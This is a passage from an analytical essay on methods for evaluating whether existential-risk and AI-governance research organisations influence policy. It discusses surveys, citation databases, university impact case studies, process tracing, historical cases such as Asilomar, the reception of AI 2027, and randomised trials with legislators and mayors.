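A workshop's organiser may not even know which change to ask about. CSER met this difficulty when it ran two exercises on a website designed by Rick Davies, an evaluation consultant. The facilitator wrote the opening paragraph of a story about the future, and each participant anonymously wrote what happened next. Participants then read one another's paragraphs, and each chose one to continue. This repeated for several rounds, and stories that nobody continued were dropped.

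The first exercise, in late 2021, was about governing risky biological research. Eleven internationally recognised experts took part, and after eight rounds 11 storylines remained. In May 2022 ten researchers, most of them early in their careers, explored how the science of global risk might develop.

The immediate results are easy to collect. Once the stories are finished, participants can mark the ones they think most or least likely or desirable, fill in a questionnaire and meet to discuss what they wrote. *ParEvo*, which Davies wrote with three CSER researchers, treats the later impact as a separate challenge for evaluators. The method is meant to better prepare people for a future they can only partly know, so an evaluator cannot list the expected effects in advance. If one of the biologists handles a laboratory accident well in 2030, she may have forgotten the exercise, and nobody will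 know how she would have acted without it.

The two exercises had at most 21 participants, so a comparison with similar people who did not take part would reveal only a very large effect. At least one round of the biology exercise had just six contributors, and a later questionnaire would probably get more replies from enthusiastic participants than from the rest. None of the four authors was an outside evaluator, because Davies had designed the website and the other three had run the exercises.

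Davies also developed an older method, Most Significant Change, for identifying changes that have already happened. CSER could borrow from it by asking participants each year for the most important thing they had done differently, then looking for a record of it, such as a revised laboratory rule. An open question would not lead participants towards the answer CSER hoped for, although their answers would still rely on memory.

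### What experts think is worth aiming for

Users of research can say whether it changed a decision but may not know whether the change lowered any risk. Funders have the same problem. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that, for many possible policy aims, the funder did not know whether success would be good or bad for society in the long run.

Open Philanthropy later commissioned Rethink Priorities to survey specialists, and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the funder, helped develop the questions. In October and November 2022 they sent the survey to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance from a long-term perspective, and 107 (47%) responded.

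Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defines an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. In global health, cheaper malaria vaccines would be an example. The survey listed 53 such goals for AI and asked respondents how they would feel about funding each one. It also asked for their theory of victory, their estimate of the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from AI, and when they expected AI to transform society.

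Rethink Priorities put the answers in an online folder rather than in its public announcement, and set a policy on how readers could share them. At first readers had to request access, which Rethink Priorities expected always to grant. Later, anyone with the link could open the folder. Funders and researchers could read the results this way, but the points of agreement and disagreement were less visible to everyone else.

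Such questions can produce a lot of agreement. For its survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), the Centre for the Governance of AI approached 92 experts, and 51 replied. It asked about 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. On average, the experts agreed with all 50, and 98% wanted companies to test models for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit them.

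A regulator could use that as a list of reasonable demands, but not to decide which to make first, because an expert who rates each item separately can approve of everything. The survey on intermediate goals has a similar weakness, since a respondent could welcome funding for all 53 goals. Asking each respondent to divide $100 million among the goals would have forced a choice. Many respondents probably also worked on one or more of the goals, and a large funder was asking them how they felt about funding those goals.

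The experts may also share the organisations' assumptions. Rethink Priorities looked for people who knew about long-term AI governance, and many of them will have read the same authors and talked to one another. Their errors are then correlated, and a large sample is less impressive than it looks. If n experts are equally reliable and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

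n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With 107 experts and an assumed correlation of 0.2, that is about 4.8. Doubling the sample to 214 would raise it only to 4.9. A few well-informed people from outside the field would add more than another hundred from inside it.

The results are best read as a record of opinion in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November. In a comment under *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, a team member acknowledged that later events had greatly changed the work to be done and that readers might notice odd omissions. They also said that two training programmes had put the survey on their reading lists, so it probably influenced some newcomers, and that a follow-up was only a possibility.

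*Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked which research or other activity would reduce existential risk most, how it would do so and whether it could backfire. He also asked them not to defer to other people's opinions. This was a sensible attempt to get more independent answers, though people can't always tell where their opinions came from.

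Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that lets experts respond to one another's views and brings out disagreements. The two rounds covered the future of AI governance in Europe and included policymakers and NGO staff as well as researchers, which makes shared assumptions less of a problem. But neither study repeated the questions about the 53 goals, so they provide no evidence of whether opinion on those goals has changed.

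### How legal advocates choose their goals

A researcher who spends time inside an organisation can learn much more about how it chooses its aims than a questionnaire would reveal. In *Existential Advocacy* (*Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*, 2024), John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, presents what he calls the first empirical study of the legal side of the movement against existential risk. He interviewed 53 people and closely observed the Legal Priorities Project, a research group. His university paid for the study, so he did not depend on the movement's donors.

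Lawyers who work for social change have often represented marginalised communities, whose members can say what they want. The advocates Bliss interviewed could not ask future generations because, as one of them put it, there is "no time travel". They instead used what Bliss calls the "priorities methodology", a formal process for choosing the goals and strategies that seem likely to have the greatest impact while limiting the effect of cognitive biases. They saw advanced AI as the top source of existential risk. Bliss also describes a culture that values uncertainty, careful deliberation and dissent.

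The advocates hoped to protect future people through law, and their movement had recently expanded from academic research into law and politics. Bliss says it had already helped to establish new legal mechanisms on AI safety, existential risk and the rights of future generations, and he expects more direct and prominent interventions. One obstacle was that lawmakers would ask how they could think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". National laws may also be too narrow, because a catastrophe that begins in one jurisdiction would destroy humanity in all of them. Bliss also found that the methodology creates tensions when advocates try to mobilise a broader movement, as would be expected if newcomers have their own causes.

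Bliss could compare what members of the Legal Priorities Project told him with how they worked, which makes his account of their methods more convincing than interviews alone would. However, he observed only one group, with its permission. If the group's members overestimate the danger from AI, they will rank their legal goals wrongly however well they guard against other biases. His subjects were also advocates, who are poorly placed to say why a legislature acted. Testing the claim about new legal mechanisms would require interviews with legislators who supported them and legislators who did not.

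## Tracing influence through documents and case studies

An evaluator can search the footnotes of a published report for citations of an organisation's work. The footnotes stay the same over time, so this method doesn't depend on officials remembering what persuaded them or being willing to help.

### Citations in policy documents

Overton, a searchable database of policy documents, opened in 2019. It collects documents that governments, international bodies, think tanks and charities have put online, and searches them for references. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The software picks out the title, source and year from any text that looks like a reference, then searches for them in Crossref, a registry of academic publications. If it finds a match, it records the publication's DOI, a permanent identifier.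 It detects references to other policy documents similarly, by searching its own collection.

Murat and colleagues found a scholarly reference in only 7.7% of the 17.5 million documents they examined. The share was 4.7% for government documents and 31.0% for think tank documents. Governments published 85.7% of the collection but, by these figures, only about half of the documents that cite research. Many "policy citations" therefore come from other think tanks, so a group that reports fifty of them should say how many are from governments.

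Overton also misses many references. It counts a scholarly reference only if the work has a DOI, and small organisations often post reports on their own websites without one. It is also worse at recognising references in languages such as Japanese and Chinese. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) reports that even among works with a DOI in Scopus, a large academic database, policy documents had cited only about 5%. A lack of policy citations is therefore normal, and only weak evidence that a paper had no influence.

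A citation shows that whoever wrote the document knew of the work. They may not have read past the summary, or may have cited it to disagree. An official may also have made the decision first and then looked for a respectable source to cite.

Citation counts can also understate influence. An official who learns something at a private briefing has no document to cite, and another may copy a paragraph without giving credit. Murat and colleagues suggest that governments may cite research at a low rate partly because officials consult evidence without citing it. This matters for an organisation like CLTR, which takes its proposals directly to senior officials.

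*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by researchers at CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere, illustrates the limits of citations as evidence of influence. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* lists two official documents that cite it, one a House of Lords committee's report on AI and the other from a partnership led by the US Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The citations are in footnotes 9 and 3 respectively, and footnotes that early more often support background than a recommendation. The Lords committee reported only about two months after *Malicious Use* appeared, so it had probably already settled much of its advice. But Nick Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute, had given evidence to the committee in person in October 2017, and a count of citations to *Malicious Use* would miss any effect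 he had.

### University case studies

British universities have a financial reason to describe their influence in more detail. The four UK higher education funding bodies run the Research Excellence Framework (REF), an expert review of the universities' research (RAND Europe, 2023). The results help decide how much public money each university receives. Since 2014 the review has included impact case studies, in which a university describes what its research has changed outside academia. Szomszor and Adie (2022) report that about a fifth of the 2014 case studies dealt with informing government policy.

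The 2021 form suggested up to 750 words on the impact and up to ten sources to support it. It had no section for failures or rival explanations. Universities chose which cases to submit, and assessors graded them from one to four stars.

In 2014 the University of Oxford submitted a case study on existential risk, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*. As evidence of "considerable impact on policy", it cited invitations for Bostrom to advise government departments, insurers and others. These invitations show interest in his advice, but not what the recipients did with it.

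The 2021 cases are more specific. Cambridge claimed that CSER had created the parliamentary group for future generations, inspired the campaign for a future generations bill, and changed international norms on publishing AI research. It listed twelve supporting sources. Six were testimonials, at least four of them from people who had worked with CSER. One of these was from Lord Bird, who said that without the centre his campaign would not have started and the draft bill would not exist. He is well placed to know why he started the campaign, but he also co-chaired the parliamentary group, whose secretariat CSER had hosted.

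The dates cast doubt on the first claim. Cambridge says that CSER researchers created the group because a 2018 paper recommended it, but students had launched it in 2017. The published paper therefore cannot have been the cause, although an earlier draft could have been.

Cambridge also claimed a "significant influence" on the European Commission's white paper on AI, citing a copy of the advice that CSER submitted. An assessor could compare the two documents, but the copy alone shows only that CSER submitted the advice.

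The claim about influencing the Pope is more carefully worded. Partha Dasgupta, an economist who chaired CSER, co-organised a workshop at the Vatican in May 2014 and encouraged the Pope in person to speak about climate change. The Vatican published a report from the workshop in April 2015, which the University of Cambridge says "partly informed" the encyclical a month later. The encyclical was probably almost finished by then, so Dasgupta's conversation with the Pope is more likely than the report to have influenced it. On its fundraising page, CSER lists "influencing the Papal Encyclical" without the qualification "partly".

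*AI*, the University of Oxford's 2021 case study of the Future of Humanity Institute's work on artificial intelligence, says that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reached more than seven million people. That is about the total number of views of his TED talk on two websites, so it counts video views, including repeat views by the same person. The book itself sold over 250,000 copies.

The evidence of policy influence is mostly that one event followed another. After Bostrom testified and the institute sent written evidence, the Lords committee recommended more funding for PhD places in AI. Most universities and AI companies would have asked for the same thing. The committee also recommended that applicants for AI research grants show awareness of how others might misuse their work. Fewer witnesses are likely to have suggested that, so it is better evidence of the institute's influence. Neither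 recommendation was a government decision. Testimony to the US Congress by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, raises the same problem.

Oxford's best evidence concerns funding from Open Philanthropy, which had committed about $115 million since 2015 to projects on risks from advanced AI. In 2016 its chief executive publicly named *Superintelligence* as one of the reasons he had come to take those risks seriously. He was explaining his own decision, years before Oxford needed the statement for the REF. In 2020 a programme officer wrote in an email that Bostrom's work had directly informed the funder's decisions. However, Open Philanthropy also funded the institute, so the funder's staff had some reason to speak well of the institute.

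The universities' claims can be accurate and still leave out failures. If CSER advised on twenty policies and three changed in the direction it wanted, Cambridge would write about those three, and an assessor would never hear about the others. The REF also publishes the spread of grades for each university's subject area rather than the grade for each case, so outsiders generally cannot tell which claims convinced the assessors.

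Szomszor and Adie found that policy citations correlated with the 2014 impact grades in some disciplines. The two measures are not fully independent, because many of the case studies the assessors read offered policy citations as evidence. Adie also works for Overton.

### Process tracing

A case study contains evidence that fits the university's account. Process tracing, which political scientists use to test whether one thing caused another in a single case, also involves working out what the records would look like if the account were wrong.

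In a hypothetical example, a research group sends a ministry a submission proposing that every extreme risk should have a named official in charge of it. Months later the ministry publishes a strategy with a clause to that effect. An evaluator would first make the claim specific enough to test, which means claiming that the submission caused the clause rather than that the group influenced the strategy. She would then list other possible explanations. Officials may have planned the clause already, another organisation may have proposed it, or everyone may have taken it from the same foreign example. Before looking at the records, she would write down what evidence each explanation should have produced and how likely each piece of evidence is. She would then search, including in places where she might find evidence against the group's claim.

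Suppose she starts with a 30% probability that the submission caused the clause. She thinks closely matching wording is 60% likely if it did and 10% likely if it did not. She finds that the wording matches. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

P(caused | match) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

The match is six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and this ratio determines how much the match raises the estimate. If the phrase were common in the field, so that a match was 40% likely without the submission, a match would raise the probability from 30% to only 39%. Under the original assumptions, finding no match would lower it from 30% to 16%. An organisation that reports its matches but not its failed searches leaves out the evidence that would lower the estimate.

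The next table starts from the 72% and shows the effect of one further discovery, again with invented numbers.

| Further discovery | Likely if the submission caused the clause | Likely if it did not | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft from before the submission already has the clause | 2% | 30% | 15% |
| Another group had proposed the same wording | 20% | 60% | 46% |
| The drafter's email says she took the clause from the submission | 20% | 0.5% | 99% |

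The early draft would nearly refute the claim. The claim would still have a 2% chance of being true, because the group might have shown officials its text before submitting it. Political scientists call this kind of check a hoop test, which a true claim should pass but a false one may pass too. The email would be a "smoking gun", evidence that almost settles the matter. Officials seldom write such things down, so searching for one and finding nothing would lower the claim's probability only from 72% to about 67%. A minister's speech announcing the policy before the submission arrived would also count against the claim, as would a drafter saying she never saw the submission.

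The evaluator also needs to know how many proposals the submission contained. If it made ten, each with an independent 10% chance of a coincidental match, the chance of at least one match is 65% (1 − 0.9^10) even if nobody at the ministry opened the document. She should test a proposal chosen in advance or report the results for all ten.

Outsiders can trace influence through documents only if the submissions are public. In 2021 the British government asked for evidence on its planned resilience strategy, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published its response. Parliament also publishes submissions to its inquiries, including *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, on extreme risks, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues. Anyone can compare these with what the government or the committee later wrote. Drafts and emails would change an estimate of influence the most, but they are much harder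 to get.

All the percentages are judgements, and a group assessing itself will be tempted to choose generous ones. But a sceptic can at least say which percentage she thinks is wrong. If she thinks the wording was common, for example, she can count how many other documents used it.

### Contribution analysis

Process tracing suits a narrow claim about one clause. Many claims in this field involve several organisations and a long chain of events, so the right question is whether an organisation plausibly helped, not whether it was *the* cause. Contribution analysis, developed by the Canadian evaluator John Mayne, addresses that question. The claim about AI publishing norms in Cambridge's case study is a good one to try it on.

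*Malicious Use* encouraged AI researchers to consider assessing the risks of some results before publishing them. In early 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text. The University of Cambridge says the delay was in line with this recommendation.

The evaluator first states the question, here whether *Malicious Use* contributed to OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2. She then writes out the theory of change: OpenAI's staff read the report, accepted its argument, assessed GPT-2 and persuaded the company to wait. For each link, she also notes what else could explain it. She next gathers the existing evidence. The delay fits the theory in that it came a year after the report and was the kind of action the report had suggested.

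Next she writes the most reasonable account the evidence allows and looks for its weakest link, which in this case is the first. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI, helped write the report. OpenAI may have influenced the report as much as the report influenced OpenAI, and its staff might have delayed GPT-2 even without the report. The company could also have wanted publicity.

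The fifth step is to look for new evidence about the weak link. Cambridge's testimonial came from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and other groups, not from OpenAI. An evaluator could ask OpenAI's former staff when they first discussed holding back a model, and whether anyone used the report to win the argument. The last step is to revise the account using the answers, and to return to the weak links if it is still unconvincing.

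The likely conclusion is that the report was one of several influences, and that OpenAI's own staff helped to create the report. This is less impressive than changing international norms, but a donor could rely on it. Contribution analysis would still not show how much of the change was due to the report, or how much would not have happened without it. An evaluator who wants to credit every organisation with some contribution will also usually find a way to do so.

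### Szilárd and Asilomar

Decades after an event, archives open and the participants have less to lose by being frank. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published two historical studies by Katja Grace, then a research assistant there. In each, she examined an episode that people cite as proof that scientists can foresee a danger and reduce it, and asked whether the story is true and what it implies for AI.

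The first was about Leó Szilárd, the physicist who learned from H. G. Wells to fear atomic bombs. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's finding that Szilárd correctly predicted that physicists could start a nuclear chain reaction, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times stronger than any before it, and that such weapons could matter in the war with Germany. His attempts to act on these predictions had mixed results.

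In 1934 Szilárd secretly patented the chain reaction, and by 1936 the British War Office had agreed to keep the patent secret, according to AI Impacts. Patents normally make inventions public, so in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* Grace asked the historian how Szilárd expected this one to help. She concluded that he may have wanted to keep the technology secret or to interest the military, and that the patent did neither.

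Szilárd had more success in persuading other physicists to withhold results. The withholding largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons released by fission, and several governments then began weapons programmes. Grace thinks Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but it fell far behind the American one for other reasons, so the delay may have made little difference.

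In 1939 Szilárd and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, and the government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Grace found that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme, although a research group today would present such a committee as major evidence of its influence. MIRI notes that nobody had independently checked Grace's conclusions.

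A rival study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argues that Szilárd and the other scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco reviewed the study in *Linkpost* (2022) after a few hours' reading. He accepted that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with, but was not fully convinced that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions.

The second study, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), covers a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists wrote safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that a common gut bacterium could be made to cause cancer. Grace first asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which features made preparing for AI risk look unpromising to him, then checked whether Asilomar had them. They included a new kind of danger,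 little chance to learn from mistakes and a wait of at least fifteen years before the danger arrived.

Asilomar matched several of the features but not the last. The scientists were dealing with experiments they could already do, and Grace found little evidence that they had tried to prevent anything more than fifteen years away. The scientists also included several future Nobel laureates, so they had more scientific support than people worried about AI had in 2015.

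The effort succeeded by most immediate measures. Everyone observed the voluntary pause in research before the meeting. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. But the feared organisms turned out to be close to harmless, so the rules probably averted no disaster. It is unclear whether they would have worked against dangerous organisms. Grace points out that if a dangerous organism escaped once a month, halving the chance of escape would halve the harm if it caused a stomach bug, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if it destroyed civilisation.

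Asilomar also had effects that its organisers may not have intended, and that an evaluator would miss by checking only whether it met its stated goal. It improved general laboratory safety, which was valuable whether or not the new organisms were dangerous. It may also have drawn attention away from natural germs, which one of the organisers still considered more promising as weapons.

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often such efforts succeed. Grace acknowledges that the main actions at Asilomar may look effective because people chose them "after the fact for being important". If scientists had raised a hundred alarms and only the five that worked became famous, a historian studying those five would conclude that alarms always work. Searching more widely helps little if few cases exist. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for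 episodes in which private actors had limited a technology's dangers with little government involvement. It found six that resembled AI development, including Szilárd's secrecy campaign and Asilomar.

Grace calls Asilomar one data point, which may still be valuable to people who have few. It shows that scientists can voluntarily pause promising research, but not how often they will.

### Investigative journalism

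University case studies and annual reports come from the organisations that benefit from them. Journalists, by contrast, choose their own questions and can promise anonymity to people who would not write a testimonial.

Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* investigated congressional and government staff whose posts donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had paid for. More than half a dozen AI and biosecurity researchers, all sceptical of the network, told Politico that it was skewing how policymakers discuss AI safety. One said that constantly hearing about existential risk was pushing lawmakers towards the issue. The same researcher thought much of Washington had come to treat such risks as likely or inevitable, often with little evidence.

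This claim is about which subjects policymakers discuss, and no citation count or case study would have detected that effect. The researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding, which suggests that the donors had some power in the field. But anonymity prevents readers from judging whether a source is a disappointed rival. A change in what policymakers discuss is an outcome, but these complaints do not identify a law or rule that would have been different without the network.

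Supporters of the network can reply that companies and other causes also pay for expertise in Washington, and that repeating a warning is not misleading if the warning is correct. They can add that lawmakers may have worried more about AI because AI had improved. A reporter could try to separate these explanations by comparing offices that took the donors' staff with similar offices that did not, including what each had said about AI before the staff arrived.

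Critics and fundraisers both have a better story if the network is powerful, so an evaluator should not treat them as independent sources when they agree that it is.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years and leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. US Vice President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it.

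On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, in which its columnist Ross Douthat spoke to Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Douthat's interview with the American vice president, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, came out six days later. Vance told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes the exchange. Vance didn't name the paper, but it was almost certainly *AI 2027*. This is better evidence than a citation, because Vance himself volunteered that he had read the paper.

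A second official, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, seems to have paid attention. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus reports that Krishnan was annoyed when one of the scenario's authors pushed back the predicted date. Marcus is a critic who had called the scenario a work of fiction, so his description of Krishnan's mood may not be neutral. If it is accurate, the scenario had reached the White House, and its authors then lost some credibility there.

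Axios' *First look* (2026) repeats that Vance read the scenario and says it attracted a lot of attention from AI researchers and the media. Rodriguez and Cox put its readership in the millions. None of these accounts identifies a law, order or budget that changed because of the scenario.

Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race, and Vance said he did not know. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that people have broadly taken the scenario as a warning about competition with China, and cites the interview as an example. If so, AI 2027 may have strengthened the argument for racing, which its authors wanted to weaken. A more favourable reading is that the vice president did not rule out a pause, which is a remarkable result for one piece of writing.

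The interview doesn't show which of these readings is correct. American officials had treated new technology as a contest with China for years, so Vance might well have given the same answer without having read a page. In process-tracing terms, his answer was about as likely either way, so it should barely change anyone's estimate.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a sequel that proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe its central event as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway improvement in AI. Future evaluators could check whether such a deal was made, but the deal alone would not show that the project had caused it. They would need a memo that uses an argument found only in the scenario, or an official who can say what she believed before reading it. Vance's papers will not help soon, because the public generally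 cannot request a vice president's records until five years after the administration ends.

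## Experiments and statistical studies of policymaking

Nobody knows what Vance would have told Douthat if he had never read *AI 2027*, because a single interview offers no comparison. A randomised trial gets round this problem by studying many decision-makers. Researchers randomly choose who receives a piece of research, then compare what the two groups do. Random selection tends to even out other differences between the groups, so a large gap in what they do probably comes from the research.

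No trial has followed research through to a reduction in existential risk, and nobody could measure such a reduction. Several trials have tested a single step along the way, such as whether a legislator looks at the material or whether a mayor acts on it. In an estimate that multiplies the probabilities of each step, each trial can replace one guess with a measurement, provided the result holds for very different decisions. That is doubtful, because the best of these trials is about tax reminders.

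### Attention from state legislators

In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who direct a research group on AI governance at Purdue University, emailed all 7,300 or so state legislators in the United States. They worked with The Future Society, a small AI policy organisation, so the sender closely resembled the groups that existential-risk donors support.

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, randomly assigned the offices to receive different emails. Some emails offered expert information, with fact sheets. Others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. A control version only described the organisation and linked to its website. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics, which made six versions in all.

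An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to more material, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff (2024) give 30% for stories in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, but on either figure stories did at least as well as expert information. Offices in both parties showed as much interest in ethics as in competition.

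These are relative increases, so the number of extra offices they represent depends on how many engaged with the control email. If each kind of email went to a third of the offices and 5% of the control group engaged, about 41 more offices engaged with the stories than with the control emails (163 against 122). If only 1% of the control group engaged, the difference was about eight offices. Every office received an email, so the comparison doesn't show what the organisation gained by writing at all.

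The result is a little awkward for research organisations, because a good anecdote also attracted legislators' attention and takes much less work to produce than research. Two other findings are more useful to a group deciding whom to approach. Legislators engaged more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, which is a reason to write early. They also engaged more in legislatures with plenty of staff and money, although legislatures with fewer resources probably need outside help more.

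A click is a weak proxy for a change in the law. The person who clicked may be an aide who closed the page seconds later, or someone collecting material against regulation. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 offices receive the control email, 50 engage with it, and one of those 50 sponsors a useful bill. A story that raises engagement by 34% brings in 17 more offices. The expected number of bills rises from 1 to 1.34 if those offices are as likely to sponsor a useful bill as the first 50, but stays at 1 if they clicked because the story was vivid and have no interest in legislating. Click data cannot distinguish these cases. A story that attracts more readers may also give them a less accurate picture of the problem, so engagement could rise while the resulting laws get worse.

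The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT appeared, when legislators were probably receiving fewer messages about AI. AI policy looked bipartisan then. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Schiff and colleagues ask whether that will last, using a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states and case studies from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. If the parties have since divided over AI, a repeat of the experiment might find that the same email now works only on legislators from one party.

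*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment that gave state legislators research on randomly chosen pending bills and measured their support for those bills, which is closer to a changed law than a click is. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Zelizer says he worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern state he does not name. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four of the bills drawn at random. That gave him roughly 300 cases in which a legislator had heard his briefing on a bill and 900 in which the same legislators had not.

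The interviewer presents the experiment as grounds for optimism about lawmakers. But Zelizer had the advantage of coming from a caucus, and lawmakers might be less receptive to an outside group. Legislators also talk to each other, so some of the 900 may have heard his arguments second-hand, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were.

A small organisation could copy this design for almost no money. The parliamentary group for future generations also had 75 members in April 2020, and it had several proposals to promote. It could have chosen at random which proposals to explain to each member, then counted the parliamentary questions each member asked about each proposal. Parliament publishes those questions, so nobody would have needed to rely on the secretariat's memory or on what members said out of politeness.

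### Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil, where mayors are directly elected and have considerable power over local policy. The experiments measured whether governments changed what they did.

Hjort and colleagues' first experiment involved 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors. Each estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality, and could then bid for the findings of a real study. They bid with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and the average bid was worth about $36. They bid more for studies with large samples. On average, officials who saw the findings moved their estimates towards them, although about a quarter did not change theirs. The researchers found no sign that officials gave more weight to findings that confirmed what they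 already believed. However, the experiment measured opinions only a few minutes after officials read the findings.

The second experiment took place at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on research about letters reminding people to pay their taxes, and left another 937 uninvited. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the uninvited group, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points.

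The mayors who came were younger and better educated than those who stayed away, so a direct comparison of the two would have been misleading. Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, then scaled up the difference:

effect of attending = (adoption among the invited − adoption among the uninvited) / (attendance among the invited − attendance among the uninvited)

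About 38% of invited mayors attended, and almost nobody attended without an invitation, so invitations raised attendance by a little under 38 percentage points. The 10.3-point effect on those who attended therefore corresponds to about 3.9 points across all those invited, or about four more municipalities sending reminders for every 100 invitations. A group estimating the effect of an invitation should use the smaller figure, since it can't choose who attends.

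The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 21 points. Other results make a real effect more likely. More than a year later, mayors' and tax officials' estimates of how well the letters work were closer to the research findings in municipalities whose mayors had attended the session. The session had no detectable effect on whether municipalities used electronic procurement, which it had not covered.

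The control group makes this trial particularly useful for judging claims of influence. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have sent reminders at the same rate as the uninvited, about 42% of them sent reminders after the session, and about 32% would have done so anyway. Without a control group, an organiser could have counted the full 42% as successes. The average counterfactual share would be about 25% (10.3 divided by 42). Brian and Hilton gave the parliamentary group 67% and 95% for its two successes. Those figures could be right, because tax reminders were already fairly common in Brazil, while few people in Britain were asking for a review of risk assessment. But a group that gives itself 95% should be able to explain why its proposal was so much less likely than a tax letter to happen anyway.

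Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy to carry out and not obviously controversial, and mayors wanted the extra revenue. They acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked just as well. If so, the trial is good evidence for the value of talking to mayors, but much weaker evidence for the value of doing research first.

### Inertia in American cities

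A city that has tested a measure on its own residents should find it even easier to act on the results. Between 2015 and 2019 the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to government services, helped 30 American cities run 73 such trials. Each tested a "nudge", a small change to a letter, postcard or email meant to encourage people to do something such as pay a bill on time. City staff helped design the messages, and the cities dealt with any legal or political objections before the trials began.

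For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2023), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos spent a year contacting the departments involved in 73 trials and found out what had happened after every one. Cities had adopted the tested message after 20 of the trials (27%).

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. They adopted 30% of the messages with a statistically significant positive effect and 25% of those with no effect or a negative one. Adoption was higher where the effect was larger (38% in the top third of trials and 17% in the bottom third), but that gap could be due to chance.

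Whether a city had been sending the letter before the trial was a much better predictor of adoption. Cities that only needed to change the wording of an existing letter adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%), but cities kept sending new messages in only six of 52 (12%). DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. Departments already had the staff and routines for an existing letter, but someone had to decide to send a new one again. The gap was just as large within the same city, and also appeared for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. In a follow-up survey, city employees said they most needed decision-makers to treat adoption as a priority, and ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

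Trials were not randomly assigned to use an existing letter, so this comparison is weaker than the one in Brazil. Departments may have believed more strongly in the letters they already sent. But the gap remained after DellaVigna and colleagues controlled for policy area, city, staff seniority and several other differences.

They had also asked 118 people, including researchers, government workers and staff of nudge units, to predict the results. The average forecast for overall adoption was 32%, close to the actual rate. But the forecasters expected existing letters to have an advantage of only 11 percentage points, when the actual figure was 55. Even the government workers guessed only 22. An organisation that asks experts to fill in the probabilities in its theory of change could likewise get a reasonable final number but be wrong about which step usually fails.

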